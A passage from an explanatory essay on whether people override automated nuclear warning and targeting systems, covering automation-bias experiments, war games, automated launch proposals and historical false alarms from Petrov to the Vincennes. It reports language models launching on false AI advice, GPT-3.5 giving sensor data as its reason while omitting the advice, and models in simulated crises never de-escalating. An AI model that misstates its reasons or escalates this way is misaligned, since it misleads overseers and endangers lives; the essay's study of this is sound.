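However, the fifth crisis contained only a false warning, so a participant who had decided to ignore the AI altogether would have looked perfectly trained. Participants may have learned from the failure to compare the AI's output with the evidence, or they may have developed algorithm aversion. Distinguishing the two would require another crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were ambiguous. The test also came within minutes of the failure, whereas an officer might go years between a training exercise and a real false alarm.

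The participants were not the people who would make such decisions. Their average age was 27, and 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7% had expertise in nuclear security, and 9% (about ten people) had some military affiliation. No group received the same warning from a human adviser, so participants may have been deferring to any adviser with a good record. The West Point cadets responded to human and AI advisers in much the same way, which makes this plausible.

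In the same thesis, two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also went through the crises, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. After four good predictions from the AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave the early-warning data as its reason and did not mention the AI's advice.

Developers have long since replaced both models, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. But a second model that reads the first one's conclusion is not an independent check, because it can repeat the first one's error, just as two sensors with a common fault can give the same false reading. An officer who saw both models agree and give a plausible explanation would have more confidence in the warning, even though their agreement added no evidence for it.

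### A few minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. The name is slang for the card of codes that a president uses to confirm their identity when ordering a launch. The participant takes the oath of office as president and soon learns that an attack may be on its way.

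A journalist's account, reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes one session. Sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. The voice in the headset said with high confidence that they were heading for the United States, probably for its missile silos, and the estimate of American casualties was 2 million. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide carrying the launch plans had been trained to say nothing.

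In the scenario, the president has about 15 minutes before the missiles destroy the silos, and seven or eight of those minutes to decide. Weiner and Kütt recruited Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, often escalating the conflict, even after warnings about uncertainty or a possible false alarm.

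Riles does not give the number of participants or say whether the professionals behaved differently from the students. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes one experiment and two "controlled observations", and argues that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and of interviews held afterwards, to be opened in December 2025. Other researchers will then be able to check whether and when each participant questioned the warning.

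The two-thirds figure does not measure automation bias, because a participant could have believed the warning and held fire, or doubted it and launched in case it was true. Weiner thinks people in a crisis fall back on the language and habits of institutions and protect military assets ahead of human lives. That would explain why someone quite unsure about the warning would launch. A president who thinks losing the silos means losing the war will launch on much weaker evidence than one who counts on the submarines to retaliate.

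Some participants might have refused to launch if the list had included that option. In a later survey experiment, Weiner gave some people a set of nuclear options and gave others the same set plus an option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in 2025 that more people declined to launch when they saw that option. Many of the extra refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They could have declined even if the option wasn't listed, but Weiner thinks it wouldn't have occurred to them.

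Adding options can also make people more willing to choose a nuclear strike. Slovic, Post and colleagues asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. Many people declined when offered only one strike. When offered two, one killing 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million, some of the people who would have declined chose the smaller strike, apparently because it now looked moderate. Marketers call this the decoy effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes the work and warns that such effects could distort the judgment of military and civilian leaders as well as the public.

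The wording of a screen or briefing card may affect how often people override, even when nobody doubts their authority to do so. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. This seems to have little downside for a government. But survey respondents choose "do not launch" without watching missiles approach, and Weiner and Kütt have not reported adding the option to the virtual-reality version.

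Slovic (2023) gives a reason to expect people to show less restraint when they make decisions than when they state their values. People can say they care about foreign civilians without weighing that concern against other goals. When they have to choose, they favour the objective that is easiest to justify, which for a government is usually national security. A president who sincerely says that nuclear war must never start by mistake may still find launching easier to justify than waiting.

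### What officials and officers did in war games

Experienced players have often been more restrained. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of Cold War games played by American officials and officers. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. This suggests that people in government may need far more certainty before launching than the thesis participants did.

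But the players in those games were mostly deciding whether to escalate a war, not whether to believe a sensor, and they worked in teams with time to argue. The same reluctance would make an officer or a president slower to act on any warning, true or false. That helps if the warning is false, but it is not evidence that the players could have told a false warning from a true one.

Players in more recent games have sometimes given up the launch decision altogether. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, designed one in which a country's nuclear command system may be vulnerable to a cyber attack. The players included officers, officials and academics from many countries. In one version, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit such a weakness in their opponent's system launched a nuclear attack.

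Some players who feared losing their own command system, and with it the ability to order a launch, delegated launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, Schneider said in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players who feared a total breakdown wanted to automate their launch capability completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate.

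These two responses to the same fear differ in whether a person can override the decision to launch. If a president delegates to 20 officers, any of them can refuse to fire, though any of them might also fire by mistake, whereas nobody can refuse if the president delegates to an algorithm. The players who chose automation wanted to ensure retaliation, and an officer who might refuse is an obstacle.

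Schneider's observation is striking because her players had relevant experience, but it does not give a rate. The game was short and stressful by design, and players generally did not specify how the automation would work. They could order an automated response without deciding which sensors would trigger it, how much evidence it would need or who could switch it off. Some might have changed their minds if the game had required them to write those rules.

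Leaders might also delegate because a machine appears to make the same choices as their advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that its imagined players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices. The study did not test responses to a nuclear warning, but broad agreement would be little reassurance there, because the value of a human override lies in the rare case where a cautious officer departs from what most people or models would do.

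Language models playing against each other in simulated nuclear crises have shown little of the Cold War players' restraint. Belshaw, in *It's so over*, quotes an account of games by the strategist Kenneth Payne in which the models had eight ways to de-escalate, from a minimal concession upward. None chose accommodation or withdrawal. When one model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. Nobody in these games had the job of stopping the models, so the games are evidence of how a system might act if a leader delegated to it, but not of whether the leader would intervene.

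### The case for a launch that nobody can stop

Some strategists think that letting a person override a nuclear launch can weaken deterrence. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that a country would retaliate, but retaliation may be irrational by the time it is due. Retaliating gains a country nothing if the enemy can destroy it in return. An enemy who knows that a person must make the final choice can hope that the person will decline.

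Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, compared a nuclear standoff to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that real leaders cannot fully give up control in this way, because someone must still consciously choose to use nuclear weapons. An automated launch system would remove most of that choice.

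The Soviet Union built a nearly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and for evidence that the military leadership no longer existed. If it found both, three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles. The officers could presumably have refused. Because the system also required signs of an explosion, a false satellite warning alone would not have met its conditions. In 2019 two American authors, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States develop its own automated system because faster weapons were reducing the time available to respond.

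In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* and the academic paper behind it, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a threat more convincing. They asked British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read a version in which President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft but didn't mention nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some cases Putin kept control of the launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically when Russian early warning detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

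The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the public in September 2023, on about 1,060 more in February 2024, and on 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control for the September 2023 public sample and the Members of Parliament.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
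|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | Up 12.3 points | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use them by mistake if NATO did not intervene | Up over 13 points | Up 1.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to defy the threat | "Strongly opposed" rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 points |

For the second public sample, the researchers toned down the automated version by removing a sentence that said a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant. Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. In the first sample, the share who thought Russian nuclear use was likely rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat,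 automated or not.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects of automation as meaningful but modest. The politicians' answers also do not fit the theory well, because they were more willing to back down from an automated threat but did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or that they would find it easier to explain a retreat to voters.

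The public's answers raise a further difficulty. Let q be the chance of nuclear attack if NATO intervenes and a the chance if it stays out. Let L be the loss from an attack and B the benefit of defending Estonia. A government that simply weighs these should intervene if:

B > (q − a) × L

The threat works through the difference between q and a, because backing down does not remove the risk of an accident. In the first public sample, automation raised both by about the same amount. If those answers are read as probabilities, people had no more reason to back down than before, yet more of them wanted to. They may have been reacting to the overall danger rather than to how much backing down would reduce it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident could help the country making the threat, but in this calculation it helps only if that country would switch the system off once its opponent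 backed down.

The main objection to automated launch is the risk of accidents, and Schwartz and Horowitz share it. The imaginary Russian system would fire as soon as its sensors reported a NATO attack, and no one would be there to notice if the report was false. The warning system in the earlier worked example gives one false alarm in every 10,000 shifts. If it could launch by itself on any alarm, it would start a nuclear war about every nine years. Requiring several sensors to agree would greatly reduce the risk, but engineers could not test the system against a real attack. Hackers might also trigger or disable it.

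The credibility argument also depends on the enemy knowing that no override exists. In the experiment, British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had given the order. A real government would be unlikely to publish its software, and it would have good reason to claim that the launch was automatic while secretly keeping a way to stop it. Its enemies would know this and discount the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work without being fully believed, particularly if it comes from a leader who is losing a war and might take the risk. But they conclude that NATO countries should not automate their own launches.

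None of the 117 politicians had to operate such a system or decide whether to stop one. Their answers are evidence that automation could give a government some bargaining power, and so tempt it to give up the override, but they are not evidence of what an officer with an override would do.

### Whether players launch too easily

Players know that no one will die, which probably makes them more willing to launch. In the thesis experiment, about three of the 34 people who had no AI ordered a nuclear first strike even though the indicators were not alarming. If real leaders launched that often, there would have been a nuclear war long ago. Some players may want to see what happens, and in a simulation about launching missiles, waiting can feel like failing to take part. The restraint of the Cold War officials also suggests that novices launch more often than people who have worked with nuclear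 plans.

Other features of a game make launching less likely than it might be in a crisis. A player who has heard of Petrov may suspect that the warning is a trick. Nobody in the thesis experiment was exhausted, frightened for their family, or under pressure from a general to hurry. Participants' trust in the machine rested on four good predictions, whereas an officer might have seen it perform well for years. A real system might also combine thousands of indicators, far too many for the officer to check. The thesis gives several of these as reasons to expect more automation bias in reality, but it also gives reasons to expect less, such as the greater care people take when the stakes are high.

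These influences don't affect every result equally. If a game makes everyone somewhat more willing to launch, it raises the launch rate in all the groups, but the difference between people with and without an AI may remain. The 31.4% launch rate is therefore a poor forecast of what a president would do, but the rise from 8.8% is reasonable evidence that a machine's good record can lead people to discount what they can see for themselves. The virtual-reality result, in which two-thirds launched, is harder to interpret because no comparison group received a weaker warning or no warning.

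It is also unclear how far results from the public apply to leaders. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experiments and found that elites and the public almost always responded in the same direction, and usually by a similar amount. Nuclear questions seem to be an exception, since several studies found larger gaps between the two groups. The British politicians responded to automation much less than the public did on two of the three measures.

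Better evidence would require officers or officials, a machine with a long record, and both true and false warnings. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with participants who included military advisers, uncertain information, and AI-assisted inputs. Repeating the existing experiments would also help. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of 256 articles, found renewed interest in the subject but only some evidence that researchers had moved beyond scattered, one-off studies. The finding that an earlier AI failure affects launch decisions may be the most useful one for training a warning crew, but it rests on one such study and the choices of about 80 people.

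## What officers did when early-warning systems gave false alarms

Warning crews have faced many false alarms, and as far as anyone knows, no government has fired a nuclear weapon because of one. In the best-documented cases, officers disbelieved the warning within minutes, but some warnings still had effects. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines so they could escape an attack that duty officers already doubted was happening.

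### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a closed site south of Moscow where Soviet crews ran the Oko warning satellites. The accounts agree on the order of events but give few clock times, and most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years later.

An alarm went off and the word "Start" flashed on the panel in front of Petrov, according to The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). The computer had classified a satellite signal as the launch of an American missile. The Sun Journal reports that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up to look at Petrov, who ordered them over an intercom to sit down and get back to work. Within a few minutes the computer had reported five launches in all, enough to raise the warning to "missile attack".

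Petrov could check the alarm in several ways, but none was conclusive. The nuclear analyst Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew tested the equipment and software and found no malfunction. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Operators also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no missiles. Podvig treats this as a failure to confirm the launch, but the research institute Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented a visual check. If so, the lack of visible missiles was only weak evidence against a launch. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, but according to Physics Today it would not have detected real missiles until minutes later.

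Petrov reported to the command centre of the early-warning army that the alarm was false. He had less than ten minutes to assess the threat, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. The system had apparently already sent the alarm up the chain to the General Staff, so he could not have kept it from his superiors, but he could give them his opinion of it.

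He later said that he thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense autumn, and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also said he knew that the system was unreliable and new, as the armed forces had formally accepted it only the previous December. According to Chatham House, even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system could not technically have justified it in those conditions. In terms of Bayes' rule, he had a low prior and reasons to treat the alarm as weak evidence.

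Petrov also said later in life that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at "50/50". If he remembered correctly, he didn't rely on the evidence alone when he reported it as false. He would also have judged that wrongly confirming an attack was worse than missing a real one.

### Whether he alone prevented a war

The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff all ranked above Petrov's. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false whatever Petrov reported. If all three had believed it, the General Staff could have called the political leaders, who could then have issued a "preliminary command". This command would have made Soviet launch systems physically able to carry out a launch order, which they could not do in peacetime.

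It was not an order to fire. The General Staff would next have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still have chosen not to respond. There would have been no explosions that night, because there were no missiles.

Chatham House, by contrast, argues that the alarm could easily have led to nuclear retaliation. Soviet leaders had feared an American first strike for years, and three weeks earlier their forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. But Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch under attack, not on warning, which weakens its argument considerably. Podvig's reconstruction is limited too, because almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are public and he has to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He also acknowledges that the Soviet system technically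 permitted a launch on warning alone. Frightened leaders might therefore have departed from any plan to wait for an attack.

The claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence. He correctly overrode the machine's assessment at one point in a chain, and several other people would have had to fail before anyone launched. This does not diminish his decision, since he could not know what they would do.

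A related claim is that most officers in Petrov's place would have confirmed the attack. Kania (2018) argues in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that another officer "may very well have trusted" the system. Petrov was unusual in being an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

A less famous incident suggests that scepticism was fairly common among Soviet officers. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically ordered about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the rest recognised the order as a mistake. This is unusually good evidence because many officers faced the same error. If they decided independently, one in thirty obeying is compatible with a true rate of obedience from 0.1% to 17%, but they may not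 have, since a doubtful officer could have telephoned another centre. The story also comes from a book by a retired Soviet colonel, published decades later. An unexplained order in peacetime may also be easier to doubt than a report of incoming missiles.

### The exercise data of November 1979

American officers could compare several screens. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed data from all the warning sensors and sent the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, an alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. All four also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

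On 9 November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed its data into the live warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that the false attack appeared at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. According to a later Archive release, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

Petrov's best argument would have been useless here, because the simulation showed the sort of all-out attack that officers had trained to expect (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The raw sensor data revealed that the alarm was false. According to a declassified memorandum from the National Security Archive, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the sensors that should have detected them were working normally and had detected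 none.

The test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. According to the declassified memorandum, commanders did not activate any nuclear-armed aircraft or order a higher alert for any nuclear forces. The memorandum was written much closer to the event and is probably more reliable, though officials had some reason to play down such an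 embarrassment.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took any alert action.

The next failure, on 3 June, lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction on Podvig's website, combines several declassified accounts that conflict in places. It supports roughly this sequence:

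| Eastern time | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC's screen has cleared | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC sees 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
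| 2:39 | Soon afterwards, a screen shows 220 missiles that have already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the conference to a higher level |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
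| 2:58 | | SAC ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern expected of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown went further in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, writing that the absence of sensor readings had made duty officers aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false.

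SAC started its engines anyway, and Brown explained that it took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Even a small chance of an attack may justify starting a bomber's engines, because a bomber still parked when the warheads land is lost. Hart and Goldwater called the order prudent.

The order still carried risk. Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed official would not rule it out and hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

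It is harder to defend the Pentagon duty officer's decision to call a higher-level conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. Such a conference brings in senior commanders to consider a possible threat. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. But the conference also set off the launch of Pacific Command's aircraft, which by the senators' account took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls the senators' explanation "way too generous" and blames checklists that gave the officers no simple way to declare the display untrustworthy and stop. The officers rejected the warning in a few minutes but spent most of the 33-minute incident undoing its effects.

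The error recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce it. NORAD formally reported no attack three and a half minutes after the first false display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June, and the Pentagon closed its conference after two minutes. Having seen the machine fail three days earlier probably helped, as seeing their AI make a mistake seems to have helped participants in the nuclear launch experiment. NORAD was also looking for this fault.

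Strategic Air Command (SAC) had seen the same failure before, yet its crews started their engines again within two minutes, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack, so his opinion of the display made little difference. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, records that SAC would now wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors themselves reported missiles.

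### A real rocket and a mistaken person

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than any rocket launched there before, and on radar it resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Norway had written to neighbouring countries the previous December to announce the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the crew of the Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. The radar correctly detected a rocket, and the warning system seems to have raised an alarm.

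The equipment was working, so checking it could not have shown the crew whether the rocket was a weapon; they needed to know about a letter instead. Public accounts do not establish who first doubted that the rocket was a weapon, or how long it took to rule out an attack.

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders. In many retellings, he decided within minutes whether to retaliate. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. No account describes the leaders issuing a preliminary command. The incident shows how a missing document can turn a correct detection into a false alarm, but it is poor evidence about how officers or presidents override machines.

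Human error, not a sensor, caused the false alarm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. An employee of the state's emergency management agency mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The US military told the agency within minutes that there was no missile, but residents waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones, partly because the agency had not prepared one. As at the Pentagon in 1980, people established that the alarm was false much faster than they withdrew the warning. The agency later required two people to send an alert, to guard against the kind of error that an officer in the loop can also make.

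### What the American counts can prove

These famous alarms were a tiny share of the total. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between the American command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, called because a sensor had detected something or crews had adjusted the sensors. The command posts held another 147 conferences, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980).

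Commanders raised only four alarms to the next level, the threat assessment conference, including those of 9 November and 3 June. Another came on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine launch. Colonel William Odom, an aide at the White House, took a call about it at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The remaining alarm came on 15 March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise and one seemed to threaten an unusual area. No alarm reached the third level, which brings in the president.

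It is tempting to read 147 alarms without a disaster as proof that the human safeguard works. Suppose that each alarm has the same probability p of leading people to respond as if the attack were real, and that the alarms are independent. The chance of n alarms passing without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

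(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 150 serious alarms, all correctly dismissed, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% per alarm. At the American pace of 98 such alarms a year, that would mean about two failures a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the count alone is not enough to establish that.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. Forty years without a launch on a false alarm would cap the rate of such launches at about 7.5% a year (3 ÷ 40), however many alarms there were each year. Even that limit holds only if the machines, the crews and the political situation stayed much the same.

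Most of the 147 alarms were probably easy to dismiss, so they are weak evidence of how officers would handle one that looked real. If we count only the four that commanders raised to the second level, a perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. (This figure comes from the full equation, because the shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.) The alarms were also not all independent, since the same chip caused those of 3 and 6 June.

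The official figures are also incomplete, because NORAD kept no records before June 1980 of warnings caused by faults in its own computers and communications equipment. In these cases, an officer has to overrule a machine that has detected nothing. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that there were two or three such warnings a year.

A national record without a launch doesn't show how well individual officers judged alarms either. If one officer wrongly believes an alarm and the next corrects the mistake, the record still counts as a success. Because no real attack came, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have a perfect record. Brown had this in mind when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause crews to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly wondered whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

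### Which cases become known

Governments have hidden many of these incidents. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. The alarm of 28 May 1980 was not public until the National Security Archive released Brown's memorandum in 2012. In it, Brown advised pursuing repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

Recollections fill some gaps in the record, but they are not always reliable. In a well-known story, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski learned by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was about to call the president when another call revealed the mistake. Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff, dated this to 9 November 1979 in a memoir published in 1996. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better with the time of the alarm and the 2,020 missiles on SAC's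 screen, but it remains uncertain. Accounts of Petrov's response also differ. In a news article held by the National Security Archive, he decides not to notify his superiors, while in Podvig's account he calls them to report a false alarm.

The cases that became public probably give too favourable a picture of how officers responded to false alarms. Petrov and the journalists who covered him had reason to publicise his story, but an officer who confirmed a false attack before superiors caught the error would have had strong reason to keep quiet. Podvig describes a somewhat similar case, which is much less famous than Petrov's. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese attack to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes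 before the simulated missiles would have landed. The record may also be skewed because a nuclear strike in response to a false alarm might have left no one to study it.

Even a correct override could damage a career. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over his paperwork, according to RFE/RL. He believed they could not have rewarded him without blaming the system's designers.

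### Doubt without a record of failure

Soviet crews had good reasons to distrust their equipment. Podvig found that operators widely considered the warning systems unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions. Historians cited by Chatham House estimate that 12 Oko satellites had failed by the time of Petrov's alarm. American crews had more dependable sensors, but they practised dismissing harmless signals several times a day.

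A system with a long good record would give its crew little reason to distrust it. If it also filtered out harmless signals, the crew would get little practice at judging them. Kania expects today's officers to be considerably less willing than Petrov to question a machine, because people increasingly rely on algorithms in daily life. No real alarm has tested this, but the experiments on trusted machines are consistent with it, and Petrov listed the system's poor reliability among his reasons for doubting the alarm.

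Officers in 1979 and 1980 could see that NORAD's computer disagreed with the satellites and radars, so they did not need to distrust the computer in general. A crew could keep making that comparison even after years of flawless service, if it still received the sensor data separately and knew how to read them. The 2023 reconstruction imagines the same night with an AI-generated assessment on the screen instead of the erratic numbers. A call to NORAD might then fail to establish whether the alarm was false, if the officers there did not know how the system had produced the assessment.

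## What officers did in real air-defence and targeting decisions

Air-defence crews often have minutes or seconds to decide, and if they believe a false warning, people may die before a superior can correct them. Military inquiries have examined several such errors closely, sometimes using recorded radar data. For recent targeting errors in Gaza and Iran, the public still depends mostly on journalists and their unnamed sources.

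### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The disaster prompted the TADMUS programme.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2024 review of automation bias that Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, this was a clear case of people rejecting a machine that was right. The Navy's inquiry, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that summer, supports only part of this account.

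Fogarty's team could compare the crew's reports with the data that Aegis had recorded.

| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A code of a type that civil and military aircraft both use | Also a military code that they associated with F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing, at about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
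| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and accelerating |

Aegis measured the flight correctly but did not identify it as an airliner. Crews gave each radar track an identity, such as friendly, unknown or hostile, either by hand or through rules they had set in advance. The crew of Vincennes had labelled this track a presumed enemy soon after takeoff because it came from an airfield with military aircraft.

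The military code was probably genuine but came from another aircraft. The operator had to select the area from which the system would accept transponder replies, and apparently left it set to the airport after the airliner had flown on. Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. Fogarty's team thought that crew members under stress had unconsciously interpreted later data to fit the idea that a fighter was attacking. Later analysts have suggested that Aegis contributed, because it changed the airliner's track number and reused the old number for a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data.

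The displays also made the mistake easier to make. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain's large screens did not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding it to them when he endorsed the inquiry.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle. His ship, USS Vincennes, broadcast warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no reply. When one officer told him the aircraft might be commercial, he raised a hand to show he had heard. A sailor checked a civilian timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be no threat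 but did not challenge Vincennes.

Rogers never received an automated identification of the aircraft as an airliner, so he could not have rejected one. He trusted people who had misread a machine's accurate output. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show the risk when an organisation favours human judgment over automation. They have reasonable evidence that the Navy was such an organisation: several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, and a 1991 training manual warns that transponder equipment may be faulty. But this crew was hardly too sceptical of its equipment, since it accepted a stray transponder reading as proof that the aircraft was a fighter.

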